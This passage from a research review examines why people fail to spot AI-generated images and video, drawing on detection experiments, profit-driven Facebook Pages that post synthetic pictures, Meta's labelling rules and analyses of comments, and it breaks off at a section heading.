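If people recognize synthetic images by spotting errors, pictures with more in them should be easier to recognize, because the generator has more chances to make errors. Kamali and colleagues found some support for this. Viewers recognized 72.7% of synthetic portraits, 77.2% of full-length pictures of one person and 76.2% of posed groups. Portraits usually have a blurred background and a simple pose, and people are used to seeing retouched portraits of real people. But viewers recognized only 73.4% of candid groups, the most complex scenes, which is barely higher than for portraits. The study left out the easiest pictures, which may have hidden part of the difference, since the most obvious failures tended not to be portraits.

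The players studied by Roca and colleagues did best on portraits and found landscapes hard. Kamali and colleagues used only pictures of people, so their apparently opposite result does not necessarily conflict with this one.

Selection had a larger effect than complexity. The researchers reran the prompts for 39 of their synthetic images at least 11 times each and kept every result. The original images were harder to recognize as synthetic than 84% of the 482 new ones. The difference was greatest for the most convincing originals. When viewers had recognized an original only 30–50% of the time, they recognized the new versions 31 percentage points more often on average, compared with 4 points for originals they had recognized more than 80% of the time.

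People who post synthetic pictures in bulk are unlikely to choose them so carefully, and the nested sinks in the tiny-home pictures suggest that whoever posted those did not. Inattention may therefore explain more of the mistakes people make in an ordinary feed than experiments on hand-picked images suggest. But the tiny-home pictures came from 2024 generators. Newer generators make fewer visible errors, so people who look closely have fewer to find, which fits the fall in detection rates that Das reports for recent models.

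### Noticing without being asked

The visitors to the website had come to look for synthetic images. According to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), this is typical of the field, where most studies use fixed sets of material and ask explicit questions about it. The Tom Cruise experiment by Lewis and colleagues is valuable because two of its three groups were not prompted to look for synthetic material. In these groups, viewers who saw the deepfake were no more likely to report something out of the ordinary than those who saw only genuine clips.

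Some people may still have noticed the deepfake. Each group had only about 360 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect on around one viewer in twenty. Viewers who reported something odd also had to say which clip it was in. In both groups, they most often chose the second clip, which was genuine, but in the group that saw the deepfake, the deepfake was the next most common choice. Lewis and colleagues take this as a hint that people who were already suspicious had some ability to spot it.

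People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, and younger people were more likely to do so than older people, by 5.3 points per ten years of age. But both groups also reported oddities when every clip was genuine, so there was no clear sign that they were responding to the deepfake itself. Among viewers who had been warned, older people were slightly better at picking out the deepfake, by 3.3 points per ten years, and prior knowledge of deepfakes made no difference.

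This partly supports the view that people do not look. Asking brought out some ability that unwarned viewers had not shown, but most of the warned viewers still failed to single out the deepfake. The deepfake, made by the visual effects artist Chris Ume, was not obvious even when viewers were asked about it, as a sixth finger would have been. The results do not show exactly how much the warning helped, because the groups were asked different questions and a viewer might notice something slightly wrong with a face without considering it out of the ordinary.

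*Eye-Tracking Analysis of Visual Attention and Preference* summarizes research that recorded where people look. In that research, people who suspect that a picture is AI-generated look at each spot for longer and look at more of the picture. This should help them, because de Winter and colleagues found that people's success at identifying Midjourney images depended more on errors in particular places than on the overall look.

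A synthetic picture does not seem to draw this kind of scrutiny by itself. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of such studies, found no stable pattern of gaze that marks a synthetic image. In one of the experiments it covers, Bozkir and colleagues led some participants to expect synthetic faces. This expectation affected eye movements more consistently than whether the face was synthetic, and it improved some of the participants' judgements. Suspicion therefore affects how people look at a face, much as Levine's theory would predict. But the review also found that telling synthetic images from real ones became harder as visible errors disappeared.

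### Whether trying harder helps

If inattention were the main problem, people with a good reason to concentrate should do better. Köbis and colleagues tested this with 210 people, mostly in Britain. Each person watched 16 clips of unknown actors, about ten seconds long, and could replay them as often as they liked. Half of the clips were deepfakes, and everyone had to show that they understood this before starting. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first group only did the task. The second first read a text about the harm that deepfakes can do. The third could earn £3 if their answer to one clip, chosen at random afterwards, was correct.

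Neither the warning nor the money made any detectable difference. The average score was 9.11 out of 16 in the first group, 9.34 in the group that read about the dangers and 9.24 in the group that could earn money. The groups were too small to rule out a gain of up to about five percentage points in accuracy, but a large improvement is very unlikely. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people fail to detect deepfakes because they are unable to, rather than because they lack motivation.

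The comparison between the groups is too weak to support that conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that the treatments did not raise motivation as intended. More than three quarters of the participants rated their motivation at six or seven out of seven, and the three groups' ratings did not differ. The financial incentive was also modest, since someone who improved their accuracy by ten percentage points could expect to earn another 30 pence.

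The overall scores are better evidence than the comparison, and they show that a failure to look cannot explain the errors on these clips. All the participants knew that half of the clips were fake, nearly all were paying attention (they answered 94% of simple questions about the content correctly), and they could watch each clip repeatedly. They were still right only 57.6% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.48. Their answers imply that they caught about 40% of the deepfakes and called about 25% of the genuine clips fake.

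However, these clips were difficult, because Köbis and colleagues drew them from a collection of 3,000 videos that were especially hard for detection software. *Is this real?*, a later experiment with both people and detection software, cites accuracy of between 58% and 89% in earlier work on deepfake video. The result from Köbis and colleagues is at the very bottom of that range. People who are looking can do much better when a video contains more signs of manipulation.

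The tendency to believe also persisted despite the instructions. Participants answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, and 14 of them gave that answer for every clip. They may have been relying on everyday experience, in which nearly all videos are real. The result fits Levine's finding that suspicious people still lean towards belief, but other experiments differ. Pavão's participants showed almost no leaning either way, and visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website began by calling 63% of the pictures fake. That figure may overstate their suspicion, because the website did not balance synthetic images and photographs for the first few months. A website that invites people to detect fakes may attract suspicious visitors or make visitors suspicious.

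How much attention helps therefore depends on the picture, and the display times give a rough breakdown. Viewers who knew what they were looking for did better than chance on about 57% of the synthetic images after one second. When people accept pictures like these in a feed, the likeliest reason is that they never asked themselves whether the pictures were real. Another 26% or so became recognizable with up to 20 seconds of study, which few people give a picture while scrolling. On the remaining 17%, viewers did no better than chance even with unlimited time. Most of the deepfakes in Köbis and colleagues' experiment belong in this last group, and looking harder at them will mostly make viewers more confident without making them more accurate.

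## The view that a picture need not be real to win a response

Many responses to a picture do not depend on whether it is real. This view differs from both explanations so far, which treat praise for a synthetic picture as a mistake by someone who could not see the difference or did not look for it. A person who writes "Amen" under a picture of Jesus is praying, and might do the same under a painting. Somebody who likes a picture of a house shaped like a giraffe may enjoy the idea, wherever the picture came from.

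If this view is right, people should respond to pictures that hardly anyone could mistake for photographs, and some should stand by their response after learning that a picture is synthetic. Examples of both exist, though many have other possible explanations.

### Pages that post synthetic pictures for profit

Much of the evidence comes from Facebook Pages, public profiles that anyone can follow. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated pictures. In April 2024 these Pages had a mean of 146,681 followers and a median of 81,000. Their themes included houses and log cabins (43 Pages), children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13).

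The Pages often used captions to ask for a response. They wrote "No one ever blessed me" under pictures of invented old people, amputees and infants, and "Made it with my own hands" under pictures of people posing with carvings or drawings. One Page used the second caption for a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, and received 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments. Pictures that merge Jesus with a crustacean became known as "Shrimp Jesus". The technology news site 404 Media quoted DiResta and Goldstein describing Shrimp Jesus as "(perhaps) obviously an artistic fantasy".

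The most widely seen picture in the study was a much more ordinary one of a kitchen, with small errors in the stove knobs and cabinet handles. It came from a Page that used to be about cooking. In the third quarter of 2023 it had 40 million views, which made it one of the most viewed posts on Facebook, and 1.9 million interactions. That is about one interaction for every 21 views, so there is no record of what the viewer thought for the vast majority of views.

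DiResta and Goldstein distinguish three kinds of Page by what the owners do with the attention. Spam Pages send people to outside websites full of advertisements, often through a link in the first comment. Scam Pages offer products that do not exist or try to collect personal details, sometimes through fake accounts that approach people who have commented. The remaining Pages post synthetic pictures in bulk without saying so, but with no clear evidence of manipulation. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, and some had been stolen. One had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers. After the Page changed hands and began posting AI-generated pictures, it gained 328,900 followers in a week, which suggests that many were fake accounts.

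Facebook also pays some creators directly for popular posts. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (slop is low-quality, mass-produced AI material) describes a video in which Gyan Abhishek teaches the business in Hindi. Pointing to a picture of a skeletal old man being eaten by bugs, Abhishek says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes and that most of the traffic comes from abroad, mainly from the United States, where views earn more. He was promoting the method, so his figures may be too high. But Huo (2024), in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*, also reports that payouts can exceed a typical monthly income where the creators live. According to Gizmodo, people in countries such as Pakistan, India and Vietnam post dozens of these pictures a day.

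A Facebook Page does not need followers to reach people, because the main feed recommends posts from Pages that users have never followed. Such posts rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the feed promotes synthetic pictures because they attract reactions and comments. Jason Koebler, a reporter for 404 Media, used a new account to like and comment on AI-generated pictures for a few hours, and they then filled most of its feed.

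This business provides the strongest argument that people's responses do not depend on believing a picture is real. Page owners earn the same from a like whether or not the person believes the picture, so they have no reason to aim for realism unless it brings more likes. Over several months, Koebler saw the pictures change from plausible variations on real photographs to more bizarre images that were easier to identify as AI-generated. If people responded only to pictures they took for photographs, owners competing for responses should have made them more realistic.

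### Changes in Meta's rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling a wider range of AI-generated material in May 2024. It added a label when it detected a standard marker in the file or when the uploader disclosed the material's origin. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, on Facebook alone, labels appeared on more than 360 million items and were displayed more than 380 billion times. Users clicked on a label or took some other action about 26 million times, or about once for every 15,000 displays. This low rate doesn't necessarily show indifference, because people can read a label without clicking on it and many of the displays may have gone unnoticed. The figures are better evidence of how common AI-generated material had become.

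By July 2025 Meta had also removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large creators and taken action against 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Follows YouTube In Crackdown On Unoriginal Content*. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) reports that it removed more than 20 million impersonating accounts in all of 2025. It also sets out rules that reduce the reach of copied posts and can cut off payments to accounts that mainly post them. But Tubefilter (2026) notes that these rules do not specifically class AI-generated content as spam or low quality. A Page that generates its own images of a lonely veteran may therefore be less likely to be penalized than one that copies another Page's images.

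Until recently, Meta required labels on realistic AI-generated video and audio, but not on still images. It extended the requirement to still images on 2 December 2026, and EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately. Meta can now remove unlabeled realistic images from recommendations, along with accounts that repeatedly post them. Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that obviously unreal content is exempt. The rule therefore covers a realistic image of an invented veteran, but probably not Shrimp Jesus. Dupré questions how well Meta will enforce the rule, and notes that images of fake veterans were still circulating when Meta announced it.

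### What people write under the pictures

*The illusion of reality* (Miskolczi, 2026) looked closely at comments on 12 public Pages between 1 March and 1 May 2025. Seven of the Pages had religious names, such as "Jesus loves us", and others had names such as "Old House" and "The World of Roses". Miskolczi kept 146 pictures that showed at least two of eight kinds of visible error and that an online detector rated at least 60% likely to be AI-generated.

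The pictures had 11,547 public comments. Miskolczi removed comments from accounts that showed at least two of ten signs of automation, such as having very few friends or repeating stock phrases, which left 9,082. Removing another 160 meaningless or incomplete comments left a final sample of 8,922.

| Kind of comment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday wishes | 1,980 | 22% |
| Encouragement | 1,802 | 20% |
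| Religious phrases, such as "Amen" | 1,490 | 17% |
| Congratulations on handmade or physical work | 1,080 | 12% |
| Greetings and attempts to start a conversation | 720 | 8% |
| Doubt and criticism | 520 | 6% |
| Everything else, including emojis, memories and jokes | 1,330 | 15% |

Few commenters openly questioned whether the pictures were real. Of the 520 comments categorized as doubt, 84 only asked how the person in the picture had made something. The other 436, or 4.9% of all comments, said or implied that the picture was fake, some through direct warnings and others through jokes such as "Do potatoes come out of the ground washed?" Miskolczi chose pictures with visible errors, so most commenters either missed the errors or did not think them worth mentioning.

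Birthday wishes were numerous partly because Miskolczi found the Pages by searching Facebook for the words "birthday", "no one" and "wish". The counts are also approximate, because they came from keyword searches. The keywords for birthday wishes included "God" and "love", which could also appear in a prayer or a comment about a happy marriage.

#### Themes that drew little suspicion

Miskolczi concludes that the themes of old age, nostalgia and neglect were the most effective at keeping people from questioning a picture. Typical examples were couples celebrating 60 years together, scenes of village life, and a worker whose birthday everyone had forgotten. Pictures about ethnic conflict, or about a child with no birthday greetings, drew more scepticism or less engagement.

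The contrast between themes is weak evidence. The two less successful themes each made up about 1% of the pictures, or one or two images, and the paper does not report how many sceptical comments each theme received. It is also odd that a forgotten birthday would lower suspicion when the person is an adult but raise it when they are a child. The difference may be due to the particular pictures.

#### Captions and earlier comments

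Many of the posts had captions that prompted a particular response. One in ten pictures showed an elderly or poor person, typically with a caption such as "Would you like to sit down with them for a coffee?" A commenter answered, "Sure, I would sit with them!!!" Someone could naturally give this answer while thinking of lonely old people in general. Miskolczi considered the captions when interpreting the pictures but did not analyse them separately, so the study cannot show how much of the response was due to the captions.

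People also took cues from earlier comments. One person began by "joining others" in congratulating someone on their needlework, and another agreed that "everyone is right" about a man's hobby. Miskolczi calls this groupthink and argues that a long list of admiring comments makes a picture seem genuine. The list may also simply show newcomers what people usually write there, and they may join in without checking whether the picture is real.

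#### Loneliness and courtesy

Of the comments, the 720 greetings are the least like judgements about a picture. People wrote "Have a nice day" or "Good evening to you all", apparently to whoever might be reading. Miskolczi interprets these greetings as a wish for company, and suggests that the Pages offer an illusion of community while leaving people just as isolated, especially when the accounts that reply are automated. Other people used a picture to talk about their own lives. One remembered a yard like the one shown, despite growing up in state care.

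Many other comments look like ordinary courtesy. Only about 5% of the pictures had a religious theme, but 17% of the comments used religious phrases, including blessings for the person shown and their family. The audience of Pages with religious names probably says such things often. Even people who doubt a picture have a reason to respond, because a blessing takes almost no effort and does no harm if the person doesn't exist, whereas ignoring someone who is really alone might feel unkind.

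#### What the comments can establish

Miskolczi attributes the comments to cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgement. One person wrote that a picture of an old couple showed what true love looks like, and mentioned grandparents who had been together for 70 years. Miskolczi treats this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. But someone could write the same comment under a scene from a film.

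The study did not measure any of these biases. It had no comparison group, and Miskolczi did not ask the commenters what they thought. Setionago (2026), in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*, points out that the study therefore cannot establish how many people believed the pictures or how many were being ironic. The 4.9% of commenters who openly questioned a picture are only the minimum share who doubted it, since any number of the others could have doubted it without saying so.

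Some comments are better evidence than others that the writer believed a picture was real. A person who asks what technique somebody used has probably assumed that somebody made the object. Sixty comments mourned a changing climate or environment, and some of these recalled how much it used to snow. They make most sense if the writers thought the picture showed real weather. The clearest case is an AI-altered photograph of an unfinished deck, which Koebler of 404 Media found with 713 comments. Many of the commenters appeared to be real people, and several claimed to be carpenters or contractors. They argued about the size of the joists and whether the structure was safe, and one advised the owner to hire a real carpenter. This practical advice would have been pointless if they had known the deck did not exist.

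### Whether the commenters are people

The strangest pictures seem to support the view best, since it is hard to imagine that 209,000 people thought a picture of Jesus as a crab was real. But this holds only if the reactions came from people. Over several months, Koebler messaged about 300 accounts that had commented on bizarre AI-generated pictures. Only four answered, and none explained why they had commented. One sent a thumbs-up and then withdrew it, one wrote "ok", and one wrote "your welcome". The fourth insisted that the account was not fake but did not answer further questions.

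Four replies out of 300 is very few for Koebler, who usually hears back from most of the people he contacts through Facebook. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a source for a news story has a reason to talk to a reporter, while someone who once typed "Amen" under a picture may see no reason to answer a stranger, perhaps in a foreign language.

Some accounts posted the same comment under every picture. Others had years of family photographs followed by nothing but memes and AI-generated images. One woman's account posted about her job and family only in Greenlandic but commented on AI-generated pictures only in English. Koebler suspects that somebody had hijacked it without her noticing. He concludes that bots support the bizarre pictures, while the realistic ones fool real people.

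This weakens the argument that relies on the pictures getting stranger. Koebler suggests they may have become stranger because people respond to bizarre pictures anyway, or because Page owners have learned that they do not need people to respond. Most of the profiles he saw commenting on such pictures were from countries such as Thailand, Vietnam and Nigeria, which does not fit Abhishek's claim that the traffic comes mainly from the United States. Both could be right, though, because commenters are only a small part of an audience.

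Miskolczi's filter reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. The filter used repeated stock phrases as one sign of a bot, but polite people also repeat themselves, so it may exclude some of them. It may also miss a hijacked account with hundreds of friends and a long history.

### The girl with the puppy

In political cases, public figures sometimes respond and explain themselves. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024, a picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat spread online. Futurism traced it to right-wing corners of the internet. It gained attention when the conservative writer Buzz Patterson posted it on X with the caption "our government has failed us again". Some X posts with the picture had millions of views.

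The picture was synthetic. PolitiFact found several versions in which the girl's clothes, dog and boat were different, and in one she had a malformed hand. X users added a note that the picture was probably AI-generated. Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, then deleted his post. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept hers. She wrote that she did not know where the photo had come from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter", because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through".

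404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* argues that some people sharing the picture knew it was AI-generated and did not care, because it captured a feeling that was useful to them politically. DiResta gave Huo a similar explanation for political AI images in general. She compared sharing them to being a fan, since it lets people show which side they are on. This fits the pictures of Donald Trump cuddling cats and ducks, which supporters shared after he repeated a baseless claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. A supporter could enjoy and share such a picture without believing it was real.

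The picture of the girl is a less clear example. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy caught in Hurricane Helene* quotes Kremer's first post, which said that the picture was "seared into my mind" and that her heart hurt. This reads like a response to a real child. She argued that the picture's origin did not matter only after other people had challenged it, when deleting the post would have meant admitting a mistake. The episode shows that a person may defend a picture without defending its authenticity, but it does not show that authenticity was irrelevant to her at the start. Lee evidently cared enough about authenticity to delete his post, if only because of how leaving it up would look. Whether a picture continues to influence people who accept that it is fake is a separate question.

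A picture's resemblance to a photograph may also matter to people who do not believe the picture. The art historian Ara Merjian told Huo that a synthetic picture of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing Trump was clearly not Swift on closer inspection, but still affected people. He argued that a comic showing the same thing would not have caused a scandal. If he is right, a fake picture can provoke some responses only if it looks real, and better generators could strengthen those responses even if they deceived nobody.

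### How to separate belief, politeness, irony and indifference

Facebook comments cannot show how many people respond to a picture without believing it is real, because people can write the same words for different reasons. An experiment could separate these reasons by changing one fact at a time. Researchers would recruit ordinary Facebook users, confirm they were real people, and give them a realistic feed to browse, without mentioning AI. The feed would include a picture of an old man with the caption "It's my birthday, but no one congratulated me".

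The researchers would randomly assign participants to groups. One group would see the post as it normally appears, another would see it with a notice that the man does not exist, and a third would learn that nobody, including other users, would see any comments on the post. The researchers would then ask everyone whether the man existed, let them bet a small sum on the answer, and ask commenters what they had meant. These questions would have to come last because asking about authenticity makes people suspicious.

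| Main reason for responding | If a notice says the man does not exist | If nobody will see the comments | Likely answer about whether he exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Fewer respond | Fewer comment | Yes |
| Politeness to the poster or other users | Little change | Fewer comment | Varies |
| Irony | Little change, or more jokes | Fewer comment | No |
| Indifference to whether he exists | Little change | Little change | Unsure, and unwilling to bet |

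Irony and politeness would produce similar numbers of comments, so the researchers would need to ask participants to explain their responses to tell the two apart. Another group could see a drawing of the same man with the same notice. If the drawing got fewer responses than the photorealistic picture, this would support Merjian's idea that a photographic look has an effect of its own.

The experiment would need to be fairly large, because most people scroll past most posts. If 5% of participants normally responded, roughly the rate for the synthetic kitchen, the researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 2.5%. They would also have to question the people who did not respond, since some may have believed the man was real but had nothing to say to him.

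## Why measured accuracy differs so much, and whether training raises it

The first two explanations conflict on whether people can tell synthetic images from photographs, and published scores seem to support both. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, report that people judged 85% of portraits correctly, whereas Pavão's participants scored 54%. Three other recent experiments found accuracy of 60% to 65%. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used the kind of pictures people submit in legal disputes. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, used landscapes, buildings and interiors without people, and Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, used video. The lowest score comes from *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*,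 by Katie Gray of the University of Reading and colleagues. Ordinary viewers in that study who saw a real and a synthetic face side by side picked the synthetic one only 42% of the time.

| Experiment | Date | Generators | Subject | Choice of synthetic images | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | Feb–Aug 2024 | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | People | 450 most convincing of over 3,000 | 50,444 | about 75% |
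| Roca and colleagues | Aug 2024 | DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion, Amazon Titan, GANs | Mixed | Mixture of easy and hard | 12,500 | 62% |
| Högemann and colleagues | Apr 2025 | FLUX.1, Playground, Kolors | Landscapes, buildings, interiors | Researchers' selection | 104 | 64% |
| Gray and colleagues, without training | published Nov 2025 | StyleGAN3 | Faces | Facing forward, nothing covering the face | 119 | 42% (side by side) |
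| Pavão | published Dec 2025 | Midjourney v7 | Men and women | Most realistic of several attempts | 165 | 54% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | published Dec 2025 | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | Video of nature, history and film scenes | Best of several attempts | 87 | 60% |
| Kim and Kim | Aug 2025–Jan 2026 | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | Portraits | One copy of each photograph per generator | 1,664 | 85% |
| Tan and colleagues | published June 2026 | Six, including Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT-Image-1.5 | Damaged goods, receipts, deliveries | First result for each prompt | 136 | 65% |

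Averages across many studies hide this spread. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% for deepfakes of all kinds and 53.2% for images. The 95% confidence interval for images ran from 42% to 65%, so the researchers could not show that people beat chance. With so many participants, the interval is probably this wide because results varied between studies. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces. The average was 56.1%, which the researchers consider above chance. Neither average is a good guide to how someone would do on a particular picture.

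### Portraits that most people judged correctly

Kim and Kim started with 70 photographs of faces from the image-sharing site Flickr. They gave each one to ChatGPT-4o and to Google's Imagen 3, and asked each generator to write a prompt that would recreate it. Each generator then made a portrait from its own prompt. Participants judged four practice pictures and learned the right answers, then judged 20 more, half of them real, without feedback or a time limit. The mean score was 85.2% and the median was 90%.

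The volunteers came through online communities and social media, and most were fairly young. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data by age in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. People in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and those in their thirties 87.7%, but accuracy fell to 80.5% for people in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties. With equal numbers from each age group, the average would have been about 79%.

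People who used a computer scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people who used a phone. Accuracy also fell faster with age on phones, by 0.61 points per year compared with 0.23 on computers. Over 40 years, that is about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers. A small screen may hide the fine texture that shows some portraits are synthetic. But participants chose their own device, and only 334 of them used a computer, few of whom were older, so the gap may be due as much to who takes such a test on a phone as to the screen itself.

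Participants in Kramer and colleagues' study accepted about 80% of the ChatGPT portraits as real, whereas Kim and Kim's phone users identified 80% of ChatGPT portraits, and 88% of those from Imagen 3, as AI-generated.

One likely reason is that Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the synthetic faces to match the photographs, whereas Kim and Kim only covered the same corner of every picture with a white patch. Kim and Kim's phone users scored 4.0 points higher if they said they had relied on texture, and 2.4 points higher if they said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, after allowing for age, sex and the other cues they used. Editing the colour and blur would weaken these cues. The practice pictures may also have helped by showing people what this kind of synthetic portrait looks like. Much of the difference between the two results might therefore come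 from a few minutes spent editing the fakes, or from showing viewers a few labelled examples.

### How the choice of synthetic images moves a score

Tan and colleagues offer the best-controlled comparison of generators, because every generator received the same prompts and nobody picked out the best results. They began with 200 real pictures of subjects such as dented cars, spoiled food and cracked screens, deliberately chosen for their poor lighting or framing. A language model described each picture, and six generators each made one image from the description. Each of the 136 participants then judged ten real and ten synthetic images.

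Participants recognized 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 62% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and about half of those from the other three models. They also recognized 64% of the real photographs. With the same people, scenes and instructions, overall accuracy would have been about 79% if Tan and colleagues had tested only Qwen-Image-Plus, and about 56% if they had tested only Gemini 3 Pro Image.

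Participants in Tan and colleagues' study had a weak but real ability to distinguish images made by Gemini 3 Pro Image from real photographs. They called 48.5% of the generated images synthetic, compared with 35.8% of the real photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.33. Tan and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they use the 48.5% figure to describe performance on the hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance.

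The same check makes one of Högemann and colleagues' results look worse. Their 104 German-speaking participants each judged 25 photographs and 25 synthetic images, five from each of five generators. They recognized 87% of the Kolors images as AI-generated, but only 29% of the FLUX.1-dev images. They also called 41% of the real photographs AI-generated, so they accepted the FLUX.1-dev images as real more often (71%) than the photographs (59%). Miller and colleagues named this pattern AI hyperrealism. The pictures in this study had no faces, so an explanation based on average-looking faces cannot account for the result.

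However, only five images came from FLUX.1-dev, and the researchers had selected them. Högemann and colleagues calculate that differences between images accounted for 24% of the variation in whether answers were right, and differences between people for less than 1%. They estimate that their 5,200 answers contain as much information as about 197 independent ones, because answers to the same image tend to be alike. On that basis, the margin of error on their overall score of 63.7% is about seven points either way, instead of just over one. Most experiments use a small set of images, and testing more people on the same set does little to reduce this uncertainty.

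Accuracy varied just as widely in older research on video. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment by Korshunov and Marcel in which people detected 71% of lower-quality deepfakes and 24% of high-quality ones.

#### The method of making a video

Sarfraz and colleagues compared three ways of making synthetic video. Text-to-video programs make a clip from a written description, image-to-video programs animate a still picture, and outpainting extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame. Five designers made several clips with each method and chose the best. Each of the 87 participants watched 36 silent clips of about ten seconds, half of them real, and could replay them.

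Participants recognized 79% of the image-to-video clips, 49% of the outpainted clips and 43% of the text-to-video clips as AI-generated, and accepted 64% of the real footage as real. These results don't establish that animating a still picture leaves more visible errors than generating a clip from text, because each method used a different program (LTX Video for image-to-video, Wan VACE for outpainting and Google's Veo 3 for text-to-video) and contributed only six clips. Veo 3 may simply have been the best of the three programs.

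### How the real photographs and the subject move a score

Half the pictures in a typical test are real, and people misjudge some of these more often than any fake. Roca and colleagues used about 350 real images and 700 synthetic ones in their online game. Only three images had success rates below 20%, and all three were photographs from the United States National Archives. Players judged the hardest one correctly only 12.6% of the time. It shows American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of the camera's fast shutter.

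Roca and colleagues think people now associate AI with the polished, studio-like look that developers of popular generators aim for. In line with this, players found images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion fairly easy to recognize, but were right less than half the time about GAN faces, which look more like amateur snapshots. They also did worse than chance on photographs in which a generator had replaced a single object. Even observant people will therefore score low on a test that sets glossy stock photographs against casual-looking fakes.

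People also doubt photographs that lack polish. Högemann and colleagues took their real pictures from stock-photo websites, and participants judged 41% of them to be AI-generated. Tan and colleagues excluded studio shots and chose ordinary, flawed photographs, yet participants judged 36% of those to be AI-generated. They made this mistake most often with receipts, misjudging 51% of the real ones.

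In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) makes a similar point about faces. She used poor-quality webcam photographs as the real faces and had ChatGPT-4o imitate their look. She argues that hyperrealism also depends on the context in which people see the faces, so it cannot be due only to White synthetic faces being close to average.

#### Faces, landscapes and objects

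Sims reports in *Think you can tell a fake image from a real one?* that Roca and colleagues' players correctly judged about 65% of images of people, which they found easier than landscapes. The researchers suggest that people are so good at recognizing faces that they notice when one is slightly wrong.

Which subjects are hardest to judge varies across experiments. Högemann and colleagues cite one experiment in which 1,276 participants did worse on faces (47%) than on landscapes (54%), and another in which 50 participants did better on images of people (about 65%) than on landscapes (57%). Sarfraz and colleagues found that the effect of subject depended on the generation method. Viewers recognized 61% of outpainted clips of nature but only 32% of outpainted historical scenes, perhaps because old footage looks odd anyway. The generator seems to matter more than what the picture shows. In Tan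 and colleagues' experiment, people missed between 28% and 43% of synthetic images depending on the subject, but between 7% and 52% depending on the generator.

The proportion of synthetic images can also make a score misleading. About two thirds of the pictures that Roca and colleagues' players saw were synthetic, so someone who answered "AI-generated" every time would have scored 68%, more than the players' 62%. The players still showed some skill, since they called about 63% of the synthetic images AI-generated, compared with 40% of the real ones.

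### Whether people now lean towards "synthetic"

Older experiments usually found that people lean towards answering "real", but Sarfraz and colleagues report a general tendency to assume that video is synthetic. If people had become this suspicious, more of their errors would now come from judging real pictures to be synthetic. We can check this by using the rates in seven experiments to calculate the response bias c, which is positive when people lean towards "real".

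| Experiment | Real material judged real | Synthetic material judged real | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues, 2021, video | 75% | 60% | 0.46 |
| *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), images | 67% | 44% | 0.15 |
| Roca and colleagues, images | 60% | 37% | −0.04 |
| Högemann and colleagues, images | 59% | 32% | −0.12 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 64% | 43% | 0.09 |
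| Kim and Kim, portraits | 86% | 15% | 0.02 |
| Tan and colleagues, images | 64% | 35% | −0.02 |

Sarfraz and colleagues base their conclusion on the 36% of real clips that viewers took for AI. But viewers also took 43% of the synthetic clips for real, so "real" was the slightly more common answer. Both rates are close to those in the 2023 experiment with still images. For nature clips, viewers answered "synthetic" more often than "real", giving that answer for 52% of the real clips and more than half of the synthetic ones.

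Köbis and colleagues found a strong tendency to answer "real". The experiments together suggest that this tendency has almost disappeared, perhaps because people now expect synthetic pictures, but they cannot establish a change over time because each used different material. Gray and colleagues' untrained viewers still tended to answer "real" (c = 0.34), and Stockner and colleagues found that people generally judge real faces more accurately than synthetic ones.

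People's lean towards answering "real" or "synthetic" also changes with what the image shows, even within one experiment. Tan and colleagues' participants leaned towards "synthetic" for receipts (c = −0.29) and towards "real" for damaged electronics (c = 0.16). They may have thought receipts were easy to forge. A single figure for how suspicious people are would not show this difference.

### Differences between people

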